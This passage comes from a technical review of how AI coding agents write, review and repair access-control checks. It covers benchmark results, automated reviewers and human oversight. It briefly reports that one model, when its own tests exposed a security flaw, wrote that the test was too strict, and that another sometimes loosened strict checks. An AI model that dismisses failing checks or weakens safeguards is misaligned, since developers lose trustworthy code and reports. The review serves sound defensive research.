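Functional pass rates ran from 73.6% to 91.3%, but no model wrote code that was both working and secure for much more than a quarter of the tasks. Success at one scale also did not reliably predict success at another. Claude Fable 5 solved all three versions of a scenario securely in 12% of cases, and no other model exceeded 8%. For 252 of the tasks, none of the six models produced a secure answer.

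These rates are not an estimate of how often ordinary generated code is vulnerable. Every task comes from code in which somebody had already made a security mistake, and the researchers favoured large projects with complicated repairs. Grading is also all or nothing, so code that stops five attacks out of six counts as insecure.

The results varied a great deal with the type of weakness.

| Type of weakness | Scenarios | Joint pass rate over the six models |
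|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | 24 | 34.3% |
| Path and file handling | 24 | 24.3% |
| Injection | 40 | 23.9% |
| Unsafe loading of stored objects | 7 | 19.0% |
| Access control | 24 | 18.3% |
| Input validation and limits | 16 | 14.6% |
| Requests to forbidden destinations | 7 | 2.4% |
| Exposure of information | 8 | 0.7% |

Wu and colleagues attribute the order to the source of each defence. A careful programmer checks that a list is not empty before reading from it, whatever the program is for. But deciding which data to withhold, or who may do what, depends on a policy that the description omits and the surrounding code may not show.

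One task at the bottom of the table involved Syft, a tool that lists the components of a piece of software. The agent had to write a nine-line structure for settings that included a password. All six models copied the labelling style of the neighbouring settings, so the tool printed the password in its reports. The correct version differs only in two labels that exclude the fields from the output. GLM-5.3 looked up the convention, followed it and tested the result, but never mentioned that the value was a password.

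Another task concerned LocalAI, a program that serves AI models and can load files for a user. The repaired version checks that a requested file is inside the folder for models. None of the six agents added this check, so a user could request the server's password file. The benchmark classes this as a request to a forbidden destination, but, as in failures of object-level authorization, the code never checks whether this caller may have this particular object.

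The explanation fits these two cases well but access control less closely. The access-control tasks scored 18.3%, much higher than the bottom two groups and about the same as the tasks that load stored objects, where the usual defence is to call a safer library function. The two lowest groups also contain only 15 scenarios in total. On this evidence, models rarely enforce access rules that the task leaves unstated, but they do sometimes work them out.

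The experts also read 20 failed attempts by each model and found a different pattern of errors in each. GLM-5.3 tended to allow by default when a description was ambiguous, and it wrote checks that no other code called. GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced the project's original vulnerable code from memory, occasionally turning a strict check into a lenient one. Kimi-K3 treated the description as complete, and when its own tests revealed a security problem, it wrote that the test was too strict.

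A default that allows what the policy would refuse can invert access-control logic, while a loosened check is usually too broad rather than reversed. The audit covered every type of weakness and does not report how many of the 120 failures involved either problem. Copying from memory also complicates the results, because an agent that reproduces a known vulnerable file has not made a new decision about who should have access.

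The reminder helped three of the four models a lot and barely changed their functional pass rates, but most of their answers were still insecure. With the reminder, they reached about 50% on memory safety, file handling and loading stored objects, but stayed near the bottom on forbidden destinations and exposed information. Wu and colleagues do not report access control separately for these runs. A general reminder may prompt an agent to consider who should have access, but it doesn't specify who that is.

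Earlier experiments found a less favourable trade-off between security and functional correctness. When Zhao and colleagues asked agents to identify the security risk themselves, or told them which weakness to avoid, functional correctness fell by about seven points. Those experiments used older models and different hints, so the two results do not conflict.

### What 18.3% says about inversions

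The access-control group combines several kinds of fault. Each scenario has three tasks, and six models attempted each task, so readers can convert the published percentages into numbers of attempts.

| Weakness | Scenarios | Attempts | Working | Working and secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect authorization (CWE-863) | 9 | 162 | 155 | 33 |
| User-controlled key (CWE-639) | 7 | 126 | 124 | 25 |
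| Cross-site request forgery (CWE-352) | 4 | 72 | 56 | 6 |
| Missing authentication (CWE-306) | 2 | 36 | 28 | 12 |
| Missing authorization (CWE-862) | 1 | 18 | 15 | 1 |
| Improper access control (CWE-284) | 1 | 18 | 18 | 2 |
| Total | 24 | 432 | 396 | 79 |

Some of these do not concern a guard's decision about a caller. In cross-site request forgery, for example, a hostile web page makes a signed-in user's browser send a request the user did not intend. The caller is entitled to make the request, so a correct permission check would allow it. The 16 scenarios for incorrect authorization and user-controlled keys are closest to the subject of this report, and 58 of 288 attempts at them (20.1%) produced code that worked and was secure.

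A reversed guard would lower these figures. For example, the task might be to write the small rule, with functional tests for the three entitled cases and a security test in which a member requests another member's record. Code that reversed the whole rule, or only the ownership test, would fail both suites, while code with no check would fail only the security suite. None of the three would pass both suites, so the 18.3% figure does not distinguish them.

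The functional results give a rough upper limit on complete inversions. In the access-control group, 353 attempts failed the joint test, but 317 of those passed every functional test. If the functional tests include an entitled caller using the guarded operation, none of those 317 can contain a guard that refuses such callers. Any complete inversions must then be among the other 36 attempts, which are 8.3% of the total. For incorrect authorization alone, the limit is seven of 162 attempts.

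Even those limits are probably far too high, because an attempt can fail its functional tests for reasons unrelated to access. In a task on another type of weakness, DeepSeek-V4-Pro called a function that did not exist, so its code never compiled and failed both test suites, as a completely reversed guard would.

The limit does not apply to partial inversions. Claude's check for deleting a shop's products, which was wrong only for visitors with no account, would pass the functional tests and look the same in the results as a missing or overly broad check. The figures do support the claim that most access-control failures in LSCBench let in an unauthorized caller without locking out the callers in the functional tests, which agrees with what Deng and colleagues found in deployed applications. The researchers' choice of scenarios also pushes the results in that direction.

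### Whether newer models narrow the gap

A single round of tests cannot show whether the problem is going away. Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, followed seven families of models through three successive versions each, including smaller and cheaper versions where a company offered them. They collected 100 answers from each of 32 models to each of CWEval's 119 tasks, 380,800 programs in all. For each model they calculated a gap:

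```
gap = functional pass rate - joint pass rate
```

In every family, the newest large model wrote working and secure code more often than the oldest. Among the newest large models, with one attempt per task, the share of programs that worked but were insecure still ranged from 13% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The gap can persist while security improves, as it did for Google's models. Between Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the functional pass rate rose from 69% to 94%, and the joint rate rose by about as much, so the difference barely changed. The gap for OpenAI's large models narrowed from 30 points to 13, but GPT-5.6 Sol's gap was no smaller than GPT-5's. An earlier study found that the gap closed partway for two commercial families but not for Meta's openly available Llama models. In the newer study, it narrowed for all five openly available families, at least when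 a model had either one attempt or fifty.

An upgrade can also make particular weaknesses worse. GPT-5.6 Luna, a small model, was less secure than its predecessor GPT-5 mini on most of the 16 weaknesses the researchers examined closely. Two other weaknesses, in which an attacker inserts line breaks into a log or a web header, stayed near their maximum rate in almost every model. Some of the overall improvement may have occurred because newer models saw the tasks in training, but that would not explain the weaknesses that persisted or returned.

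None of the 16 weaknesses is a failure of authorization. The closest is improper signature verification, which can let someone sign in with a forged token. In Go, 73% of the working programs had this fault, compared with 4% in Python, where the library only reads a token if the programmer names the permitted algorithm. Models tended to use the simplest approach that the language or the prompt offered, so a safe default removed most of the problem, but object-level authorization seldom has a safe default.

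The gap between the functional pass rate and the joint rate is also a poor measure of inversions, because a completely reversed guard fails the functional tests and so counts in neither rate. Suppose a model writes the small rule 100 times, getting it right 60 times and leaving out the check 40 times. Its functional pass rate is 100%, its joint rate is 60% and the gap is 40 points. The next version of the model also gets the rule right 60 times but reverses the ownership test in the other 40. The joint rate stays at 60%, and the only sign of the new fault is that the functional rate falls to 60% as well. The gap is now zero, although in those 40 cases strangers can still read members' records and members can no longer read their own.

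CWEval may soon be too easy to show much difference between models. Al Mamun and Uddin built a system that looks up relevant weaknesses, writes tests before the code and uses the failures to guide repairs. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, it reached a joint pass rate of 92.1%. The gap between this and LSCBench's 25.1% is partly due to the tasks. CWEval's tasks are short functions that depend on as little outside code as possible, whereas a guard usually depends on the application's users, roles and records. A model could therefore do well on CWEval and still write guards that give the wrong users access to a record.

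### Separate rates for each direction of error

*ABSENTIA* (2026) and *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026) present benchmarks made up entirely of access-control flaws, but for finding and repairing faults in existing code. Among studies of generated rules, Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy come closest to separating the kinds of mistake. Besides the faulty prohibitions described earlier, they report that when Claude wrote policies from a single prompt, 60% of those involving ownership lacked the ownership condition, and 44% of those that depended on a record's status lacked the status condition. These percentages do not show how often a condition was present but reversed.

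A benchmark could measure both directions of error if each task came with a small table of requests and the intended answer to each. The tester would send every request to the generated code and calculate two rates:

```
fail-open rate   = requests wrongly permitted / requests P denies
fail-closed rate = requests wrongly refused   / requests P permits
```

For the small rule, the table has four rows. P permits three of the requests and denies one.

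| Generated guard | Fail-open rate | Fail-closed rate | Joint result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0/1 | 0/3 | pass |
| Whole rule reversed | 1/1 | 3/3 | fail |
| Ownership test reversed | 1/1 | 1/3 | fail |
| No check | 1/1 | 0/3 | fail |
| Any signed-in caller | 1/1 | 0/3 | fail |
| Nobody admitted | 0/1 | 3/3 | fail |

Joint scoring treats the five wrong guards alike, while the two rates separate them into four groups. If both rates are 100%, the code gave the opposite of every intended answer. If both are above zero, a reversal is likely, but two unrelated mistakes could produce the same result, so someone still has to read the guard. The two guards that remain tied are the one with no check and the one that admits any signed-in caller. Adding a visitor with no account, whom P also denies, would separate them, giving fail-open rates of 2/2 and 1/2 respectively.

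Each rate needs its own denominator because most applications deny far more requests than they permit. In the earlier example of 1,000 members with one record each, a guard that refused everybody would answer 99.9% of requests correctly, but its fail-closed rate would be 100%. For the same reason, each row should represent a class of requests, such as "member, another's record", and a model's overall score should be averaged over tasks.

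Testers need to count crashes separately from refusals, because otherwise a program that did not compile would appear to refuse everyone and have a fail-open rate of zero. They also need to check both what the program did and what it replied. Wu and colleagues found that a file-deletion test in SALLM, an older benchmark, checked for the expected error message but not whether the file still existed. A guard that deletes a record and then returns "Access denied" would pass such a test.

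Access-control benchmarks with separate functional and security tests already contain much of the material for these rates, because they must include some requests that should succeed and some that should fail. Their designers would have to label each request with its caller and intended answer, add requests for the missing combinations and publish the two rates alongside the joint score. The "floor" and "ceiling" checks that Zhou and colleagues wrote for Cedar policies already distinguish between requests that should succeed and those that should fail.

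Running each task twice, once with the access rule stated in the prompt and once with only a request for the feature, would also separate errors where the model guesses the rule wrong from errors where it inverts a rule it was given. Only the wrong guesses would go away if users wrote their policies down.

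## How well automated reviewers find these faults

Automated reviewers include static analysers (programs that search source code without running it), language models, and tools that combine a model with fixed logical rules. In 2026, researchers tested all three kinds on real access-control flaws, but none of their test sets was designed to contain reversed guards.

### What a pattern can match

Static analysers are good at finding injection flaws because such flaws look much the same everywhere. Text from a request reaches a database query without being made safe, and a rule for that need only be written once per language. For access control, an analyser can at best look for the guard that a framework normally provides, such as a login requirement, and report the routes that lack it. A reversed guard is present and compares the same two values as a correct one, so a rule that checks only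 whether the code compares the owner with the caller misses the fault, as with the 97 reversed handlers described earlier. A stricter rule could forbid code that refuses the owner, but it would raise a false alarm in the peer-review exercise, where members may open every record except their own. Similarly, a rule against refusing signed-in callers would catch the guard in the Lovable education app but also flag a sign-up page that correctly turns away people who already have an account.

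Analysers do badly even on flaws that ought to be easier to match. *ABSENTIA* reports that two popular ones, CodeQL and Semgrep, missed every flaw in 30 versions of real applications, each with a known authorization flaw. Semgrep produced 6,398 warnings, about 213 per version, but only 66 concerned the right files or routes.

In *Suspected Until Inspected*, Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026) ran the same two analysers on vulnerable code and its repaired version. Semgrep flagged 17.1% of the vulnerable versions and 16.2% of the repaired ones, so its warnings were almost unrelated to whether the flaw was present. CodeQL flagged nothing in either set. Its only query for object-level authorization is for C#, which the test did not include.

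### Reading an application route by route

A language model can read a handler and infer who ought to be able to use it. The tool that *ABSENTIA* describes, which has the same name, organises this work so that the model doesn't skip parts of the application. It needs only the source code and proceeds as follows:

1. Agents identify the framework, the database library and the way the application separates one user's data from another's.
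2. They write search patterns for this particular application, which a conventional program uses to list its routes, guards and database queries.
3. For each route, an agent states the properties that the route should guarantee, such as "an invoice is returned only to the account that owns it".
4. The agent finds the code that should enforce each property and tries to describe a request that the code would accept although the property forbids it. If it succeeds, it reports the route.
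5. Other agents look for flaws that arise only when two routes are combined.

The researchers tested it on BAC-BENCH, their set of 30 flaws from 25 open-source projects, published between July 2025 and June 2026. The set also includes the version that fixed each flaw. The agents used MiniMax-2.5, an inexpensive open-weight model. For comparison, an unguided agent using the same model searched each entire repository.

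| Reviewer | Flaws found, of 30 | Average reports per application | Reports confirmed by a stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided agent | 3 | 6 | 73.6% |
| One agent per route, without stated properties | 18 | 119 | 40.5% |
| Full method | 19 | 77 | 50.8% |

The full method found 19 flaws, but it also reported two of them in the repaired versions, so 17 is the fairer count. Most of the improvement came from making an agent read every route. The median application had 220 routes, and the unguided agent used an average of 59 of its 200 turns. In 24 of the 30 runs, it stopped because it considered the audit finished.

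Stating the properties cut the number of reports by a third but may not have made them more accurate. A security researcher who checked a sample without seeing the model's verdicts confirmed 42% of the full method's reports and 43% of those produced without stated properties. At either rate, a maintainer would have to read about two reports to find each real fault.

Of the 11 flaws the tool missed, three were on routes it had not listed. For the other eight, an agent read the vulnerable route and did not report the flaw. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5, found 22 of the 27 flaws on listed routes, compared with 19 for MiniMax-2.5. Results also varied between runs. On the eight smallest applications, a single run found 68% of the flaws on average, but only half of the flaws turned up in all five runs.

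Few of the 30 flaws could be reversed checks. Fifteen are object-level flaws (CWE-639), ten are missing authorization (CWE-862), and five have other labels. Only one of those five is labelled CWE-863, the category that covers reversed checks. The labels are unreliable, and in some cases a check was present but concerned the wrong person, object or scope. Still, a score of 19 out of 30 is very weak evidence of how well a reviewer finds reversed checks.

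The method could plausibly find some of these faults. For the small rule with a reversed ownership test, the agent would state that members may open only their own records, then notice that the code lets a member open someone else's. But the agent infers that property from the application's code, so if it took the reversed test as evidence of the policy, it would find nothing wrong.

The tool also defines a violation as a case where a signed-in user with few privileges can do something they aren't entitled to do. Taken literally, this excludes both parts of the education app's fault, which blocked signed-in teachers from actions they were entitled to take and let people without accounts take actions they weren't.

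### Making the code prove that a check works

Models can be fooled by a check that looks right. Yang and colleagues found an example in a business-intelligence platform, where users can delete the access tokens that their other programs rely on. In outline, the code does this:

```
if (ability.cannot('delete', { owner: caller.id, id: tokenId }))
  throw new ForbiddenError();
deleteToken(tokenId);
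```

The check tests whether the caller may delete a token that belongs to the caller, because the code fills in the `owner` field from the caller's identity and never looks up who owns the token. Every caller passes, so any user who learns the identifier of another user's token can delete it. When the researchers showed this code to a model and asked for authorization flaws, it reported none.

FLINT is a neuro-symbolic tool, meaning it combines a language model with a program that applies fixed logical rules. The model lists each place where the code reads or changes a stored object, and the checks that supposedly protect it, citing exact lines. The rule-based program then traces whether each value in a check comes from the caller's identity, the request, a stored record or a constant, and whether the check applies on every path to the data. If the program can't verify a check, it reports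 the problem, and the model can supply further evidence from the code. The model can flag any access as unprotected, but FLINT treats an access as protected only if the program has verified a check on it.

Yang and colleagues compared FLINT with other reviewers on 69 pairs of vulnerable and repaired code from 35 projects. All the model-based reviewers in the table used DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. A reviewer separates a pair if it flags the vulnerable version but not the repaired one.

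| Reviewer | Vulnerable versions flagged | Repaired versions flagged | Pairs separated | Near-miss pairs separated, of 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model shown the relevant code | 46.7% | 11.1% | 36.7% | 10 |
| FLINT | 85.2% | 27.2% | 62.8% | 18 |
| Codex, exploring the repository | 97.1% | 22.9% | 74.3% | 23 |
| Claude Code, exploring the repository | 91.9% | 12.3% | 79.6% | 24 |

The two general coding agents did better than the specialised tool, FLINT, mainly because it often failed to verify a correct repair. Claude Code cost four to five times as much per endpoint. Both agents did far better than the unguided agent in the previous experiment, but that agent had to search a whole application, whereas Yang and colleagues told these two which endpoint to examine.

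The last column comes from the existing test that is closest to one for reversed guards. The researchers took real repairs and spoiled each with one small change that made the original attack work again. This is mutation analysis applied to reviewers instead of tests. Nineteen of the 31 changes weakened the required permission, four checked someone other than the caller, and eight logged the refusal but let the request continue. None of the changes reversed a condition. The sample is also so small that Claude Code's 24 out of 31 is compatible with a true success rate from about 60% to 89%.

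FLINT's rules suggest that it would catch some reversals and miss others, as with these two lines:

```
if (record.ownerId === user.id) return refuse();
if (canOpen(user, record)) return refuse();
```

For a comparison, FLINT uses the operator to determine which callers have passed the check. The upper line refuses the record's owners, who pass its comparison, and leaves the record unprotected from the callers who continue, so FLINT should report it. For a call to a permission function, FLINT treats every caller who is not refused as having passed. It would therefore accept the lower line as a valid guard if the line met the tool's other conditions, even though the line admits exactly the callers whom `canOpen` rejects. Both predictions are inferences from the published rules, because the researchers tested neither line.

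FLINT found 112 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 44 of 57 popular open-source applications, and the researchers confirmed each with a working attack. The most common faults were a check on the wrong object (41) and no check at all (40). The rest included checks against an identity the attacker could choose and checks whose failure did not stop the request. The breakdown has no category for reversed conditions.

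False alarms are a serious problem. In five whole applications, FLINT reported definite problems in 385 of 786 request handlers. The researchers read the 24 reports in its most confident category and judged eight to be real or plausible, seven to have little impact and nine to be wrong. They also developed the tool while running it on their test sets, which may have improved its scores.

### Repairs that lock out the rightful caller

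A reviewer that finds a flaw often proposes a repair, which can wrongly permit some requests or wrongly refuse others. *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* measures both kinds of error. Its benchmark is also called BAC-BENCH but contains a different set of 46 flaws from six applications. Each flaw comes with a running copy of the application, a program that carries out the attack, and a test that checks whether a legitimate user can still do their work. The paper's under-restriction set (wrongly permitted requests) and over-restriction set (wrongly refused requests) are the fail-open and fail-closed sets defined earlier.

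Claude Code repaired 79.0% of the flaws on average and Codex 76.8%. Eight models that had only one attempt at a repair and could not explore the repository averaged 37.7%. Across all models and set-ups, 2,735 repairs could be applied and built.

| Attack blocked | Legitimate access works | Repairs |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 1,925 |
| no | yes | 588 |
| yes | no | 169 |
| no | no | 53 |

About one in twelve of the 169 repairs that blocked the attack also broke legitimate access. A test that only repeated the attack would have accepted all 169. A repair with a reversed guard would appear in the bottom row, since it would admit the attacker and refuse the rightful user. The researchers attribute 85% of the 53 failures in that row at least partly to faulty implementation, such as calling the wrong function, but they don't count reversals.

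Human developers make the same kind of mistake. OpenEMR, a medical-records system, had a flaw that let patients open each other's appointments. Its official repair looked up the requested appointment in a list of the patient's own, roughly like this:

```
$found = array_search($eid, $own_appointments);
if (!empty($eid) && !$found) { refuse(); }
```

In PHP, `array_search` returns the position of a match, counting from 0, or `false` if there is none. PHP also treats 0 as false in a condition. The repair therefore kept strangers out but also denied patients access to the first appointment in their own list. OpenEMR released the repair in August 2022 and corrected it in August 2024. The patient's other appointments would have opened normally, so a positive test could easily have missed the fault. A repair that Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote for the benchmark avoided the fault by querying the database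 directly for the appointment's owner.

Under the benchmark's definition of a good repair, a bad repair of an inversion can pass. A repair must block the reported attack without refusing legitimate requests that worked before. Changing the education app to refuse everyone would meet both conditions, because it would keep strangers out and the reversed guard was already refusing teachers. A test of an inversion repair must therefore check that legitimate requests succeed afterward, even if they failed before.

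### Reviewing one's own code

If the same model writes and reviews the code, a misunderstanding could affect both steps. Blain and Noiseux (2026) tested this in *Broken by Default* by asking five models to review 89 of their own programs for security problems. A solver had proved all 89 vulnerable, and the models flagged 70 (78.7%). The researchers conclude that models often have the knowledge to identify a weakness but fail to apply it when writing code.

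This result is weak evidence about access control. The study's five classes of weakness are memory allocation, integer arithmetic, authentication, cryptography and input handling. "Authentication" here covers things like password hashing and session tokens, and none of the classes concerns which users may perform which actions. About three quarters of the proven vulnerabilities were in C code, and many involved calculating the size of a block of memory. An overflow in such a calculation is a mistake in any program, but a reviewer has to know the access policy to recognise a reversed guard.

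The study also could not measure a false-alarm rate, because the models reviewed only vulnerable code. Mistral Large scored 100%, but so would any model that called every program vulnerable. Blain and Noiseux founded the company behind the analysis tool. The models tested, which include GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are fairly old.

Developers might hope to review only the code that a model is unsure about. Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, tested whether a model's stated confidence is good enough for that. Three models, including GPT-4o-mini, wrote solutions to 100 security-related Python tasks and then estimated the probability that each solution was secure. The study measures overconfidence as an average over all solutions:

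```
gap = average of (stated confidence - outcome)
outcome = 1 if the code works and resists the attack, otherwise 0
```

GPT-4o-mini's code both worked and was secure in only 12% to 15% of cases, and the model's confidence was too high by 46 to 48 percentage points. Part of this gap arose because the researchers asked how likely the code was to be secure if it worked, but counted broken code as insecure. When they considered only working programs, the average mismatch between confidence and results fell by 31% to 39%, depending on the model, but was still substantial.

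The mismatch was worse when the models repaired code in whole repositories, partly because a repair that failed to build also counted as insecure. Siddiq and colleagues give conflicting figures for how often GPT-4o-mini was highly confident in insecure code on the short tasks, 33.9% in one table and 16.9% in another. All three models are weaker than current leading ones, and the main results combine 45 kinds of security weakness. Even so, the results are a reason not to skip a review just because a model reports high confidence. The researchers behind ABSENTIA acknowledge that its confidence scores were no more useful for sorting its reports, because it gave most of them its highest rating.

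Models find real access-control faults, including in code that models wrote. When the security firm Sygnia assessed a model-written onboarding application, a model found the flaw. Claude Mythos Preview found the mismatch between organisations and projects in Supabase's code. It also found a fault in supabase/auth, Supabase's sign-in component, that let banned users keep their access.

Like other fail-open faults, the one in supabase/auth would hardly be noticeable in ordinary use. To find it, a reviewer has to consider the case of a banned user, which a model can do while reading the code. But individual successes don't show how many similar faults the same reviewer would miss, or how many correct guards it would flag.

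### What a reviewer needs to call a guard reversed

Showing that an unauthorized user can open a record proves a vulnerability, but it doesn't prove that the access check is backwards, because a missing or overly broad check has the same effect. To prove that the check is backwards, a reviewer also has to find an authorized user who is refused and trace both errors to the same condition. This requires a source for the intended policy other than the check itself.

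The distinction affects the repair. If a reviewer reports only that a stranger gets in, a coding agent may conclude that a check is missing and add one:

```
if (record.ownerId === user.id) return refuse();   // reversed
if (record.ownerId !== user.id) return refuse();   // added by the repair
```

The attack no longer works, and neither does anything else, because every caller is now refused.

A fair test would use matched pairs, each with a correct guard and a copy in which one condition, rule or default is reversed. The designer would run both versions on every class of request to confirm that the original follows the stated rule and the copy breaks it. Reviewers would see one version at a time so that they couldn't compare the two. Both versions would need the same function names and comments, and these would need to be neutral in at least some pairs, since a name like `ownerOnly` gives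 away the answer.

The test should also vary the rule, because a reviewer might just have learned which version looks more usual. With the ownership check and the peer-review exercise, each pair gives four cases:

| | Rule: only the owner may open the record | Rule: everyone except the owner may open it |
|---|---|---|
| Code refuses everyone except the owner | correct | reversed |
| Code refuses only the owner | reversed | correct |

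A reviewer that ignores the rule gives the same answer for both cases in each row, so it gets exactly two of the four cases right. It has to read both the rule and the code to get all four right.

Three figures would summarise the results:

```
detection rate   = reversed guards flagged / reversed guards
false-alarm rate = correct guards flagged / correct guards
pairs separated  = pairs with only the reversed guard flagged / pairs
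```

A reviewer that flags every guard detects all the backwards ones but separates no pairs, because separating a pair means flagging the backwards guard and passing the correct one. A reviewer that flags guards at random with probability p separates p(1 − p) of the pairs on average, which is at most 25%. The test should also include correct guards rewritten without changing their meaning, such as `!(a === b)` for `a !== b`, to identify reviewers that treat any unusual condition as an error.

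For each guard it flags, the reviewer should name one request that the code wrongly permits and one that it wrongly refuses, where both exist. The tester can then run those requests, so the score doesn't depend on another model's reading of the code. Testing the reviewer on both single guards and whole applications would show whether it misreads conditions or never reaches them. Never reaching them was the unguided agent's main problem in the ABSENTIA experiment.

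Some trials should omit the rule and offer "cannot tell" as an answer. That answer is the only correct one when nothing else in the application indicates who should have access.

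## Where human oversight should be directed

When nothing in an application indicates who should have access, a person has to supply the rule. People can also check guards for mistakes, but coding agents write more code than anyone can read carefully, so someone has to decide which rules and which lines of code get a person's attention.

### How many faults reviewers find

In controlled experiments, reviewers find many more security faults when asked to look for them. In *Less is More* (2022), Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues gave 150 reviewers 160 lines of Java with two faults. The code could write users' passwords to an error log, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, an algorithm long known to be weak. The researchers told all the reviewers to assume the code compiled and passed its tests, but varied the other instructions.

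| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the logged password | Found MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about security | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security faults | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| The same, with a 7-item checklist made for this code | 41 | 46% | 68% |

Asking for a security review made a large difference, but neither checklist added a statistically significant improvement. One reviewer who missed MD5 had assumed that someone else would assess security separately.

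The kind of fault also affects whether reviewers notice it. In an earlier experiment by Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, *Why Don’t Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), 146 people reviewed a program through which employees buy extra holiday, without being told that the study was about security. In one version, the program pasted text from the user straight into a database query, and 52 of 80 reviewers (65%) noticed. In the other, it failed to check for a negative number of days, which would have paid the employee instead of charging them, and only 14 of 66 (21%) noticed. Both groups were about equally good at finding an ordinary bug in the same code, so a difference in effort probably doesn't explain the gap. After the researchers told reviewers that the code contained a vulnerability and let them look again, 60 of the 80 people across both groups who had missed it still could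 not find it.

Records of real code reviews suggest that people can recognise most kinds of weakness. Charoenwet, Thongtanunam and colleagues (2023) studied 135,560 review comments from two large open-source projects, OpenSSL and PHP, and found security concerns in 35 of 40 categories of weakness. Because the comments cover only what reviewers noticed, they cannot be used to measure how much reviewers missed.

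Developers can miss security problems in AI-written code. Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, watched 14 professional developers do small tasks with Gemini 2.5 Pro. None mentioned security in their first prompt, although they had just discussed it in an interview. Only two caught a security problem that the task description had not mentioned. One saw immediately that a profile-update page took the user's identity from the request, so anyone could edit anyone else's profile. The other asked the model whether any security concerns remained. Experience did not predict who caught a problem, but two successes are too few to show much. People may also be more careful at work, and one participant said that he would not have accepted the same result in his job.

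### Reversed checks and missing checks

None of these experiments included a reversed check. The closest comparison is the holiday program, where one version had an unsafe query visible in the code and the other was faulty because it left something out. By analogy, a reversed check should be easier to notice than a missing one, since the reviewer can read the condition and does not have to think of the rule unaided.

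The analogy is imperfect because programmers learn from textbooks what an unsafe query looks like, while a reversed guard looks almost the same as a correct one. The logged password and the use of MD5 were also visible in the code, yet few reviewers found them without being instructed to consider security.

Khan claimed that a human security reviewer would catch the education app's inverted guard in seconds. For that guard, the claim is plausible. The condition is one line long, and the word `authenticated` appears directly above "Access denied", so a reader would be suspicious without knowing anything about exam software. The developer who spotted the profile fault at once also shows that people sometimes find access-control mistakes very quickly. Other reversed guards take more work:

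```
if (!user.isAdmin && record.ownerId === user.id) return refuse();
if (!user.isAdmin && record.ownerId !== user.id) return refuse();
```

The upper line is reversed and the lower one is correct. To tell them apart, a reader has to work through two conditions and a refusal, and know that owners are supposed to have access.

Khan's estimate also applies only if a security reviewer is already looking at the right function, because an obvious fault is no easier to catch when nobody reads the code that contains it. TechRadar quotes Khan saying, more cautiously, that the bug "might have slipped through AI code generation without proper review".

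### Choosing what to read

An example with invented figures shows how much the choice of code matters. Suppose an agent changes 1,000 functions, of which 40 make access decisions. Each of the 40 has a 2% chance of containing an inversion, so the whole change contains 0.8 inversions on average. A reviewer catches 60% of the inversions in the functions they read:

```
inversions found = access functions read x 0.02 x 0.6
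```

| What the reviewer reads | Functions read | Access functions among them | Inversions found on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 functions at random | 100 | 4 | 0.048 |
| All the access functions | 40 | 40 | 0.48 |
| Access functions chosen by a tool that misses a fifth of them | 32 | 32 | 0.384 |

Reading the 40 access functions finds ten times as many inversions as reading 100 random functions, with less than half the work. The tool that selects these functions can be useful even if it is inaccurate. If it found only 32 of the 40 and added 60 irrelevant functions, the reviewer would read 92 functions and still find eight times as many inversions as in the random 100. The tool would have to miss 90% of the access functions before its selection did no better than random reading.

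The reviewer's instructions matter as much as the choice of functions to review. The 60% detection rate in the example is close to the rate at which reviewers found MD5 when asked to look for security faults. Reviewers who were not asked to do so found the logged password only 3% of the time. At that rate, a reviewer who read all 40 functions would find only 0.024 inversions on average.

Most code changes contain no known vulnerability, which is another reason to be selective about which ones people review. *Identifying the characteristics of vulnerable code changes* (2014) examined 267,046 review requests from ten open-source projects and identified 413 vulnerable changes, about one in 650. Its purpose was to help security experts focus their effort.

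A tool that selects functions by searching for guards would skip any function that should have a guard but doesn't. The tool should select every function that reads or changes protected data, and any shared code that decides who may do so. The reviewer will probably find fewer of the missing checks than of the reversed ones. Even with perfect selection, an average of 0.32 of the 0.8 inversions in the example would get past review.

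### Other uses of people's time

People can do more than read code. They can settle the access rules, separate the work of different agents, and decide what the code must pass before release. These are the main options:

| Measure | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Approve a table of who may do what | Argument, with indirect support from a user study | Somebody has to settle every row |
| Keep the tests' author independent of the code's author | Experiments on planted faults and on models' own faults | More computing, and false alarms that people must resolve |
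| Name the required checks in the specification | Experiment on network software | Somebody has to know which checks are needed |
| Centralise decisions and deny by default | Mostly argument | Redesign, and entitled users locked out by mistake |
| Require negative tests before merging | Argument, with experiments showing that functional tests are not enough | More tests to write, and slower releases |
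| Watch permit rates after release | Argument only | Sensitive logs, and harm that occurs before anyone notices |

### Approving the policy instead of the code

A person could approve a table that lists callers, actions and objects, with "permit" or "deny" in each row, and a program could then test the code against it. The table grows with the number of rules and roles, not with the amount of code, and people can read it without knowing how to program. Vatsa and colleagues' user study of policy summaries supports this only indirectly, because it did not test whether people would notice a reversed rule.

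*Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) proposes a Verification Contract, a document that a person approves before an agent writes any code. In one example, the requirement is that users can read only documents they own. The contract turns this into claims that a test could disprove. One such claim is that no request by one user ever returns another user's document, whether directly or through a list, a search, a later page of results or an export. The contract also specifies what evidence the tests must provide and lists any questions the requirement leaves open.

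The weakness of this approach is that a person can approve only the cases they are shown. Sion and April's example left open whether an administrator may read every document. In their experiment on such a service, AI verifiers working from the specification often raised questions about unclear points, but none of the questions concerned administrators. For the small rule, that omission would leave half of the policy undecided.

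People may also approve a wrong answer because it is already filled in. If a tool derives the table from the code, a reversed ownership test appears as "member, another's record: permit", which a busy reader may accept. It is safer to have the person fill in the answers before seeing what the code does, but this takes longer, and nobody in these studies tested it. Sion and April's experiment did not use contracts or human approval, and they call for a user study of whether their reports help people make better release decisions.

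### Keeping the tests independent

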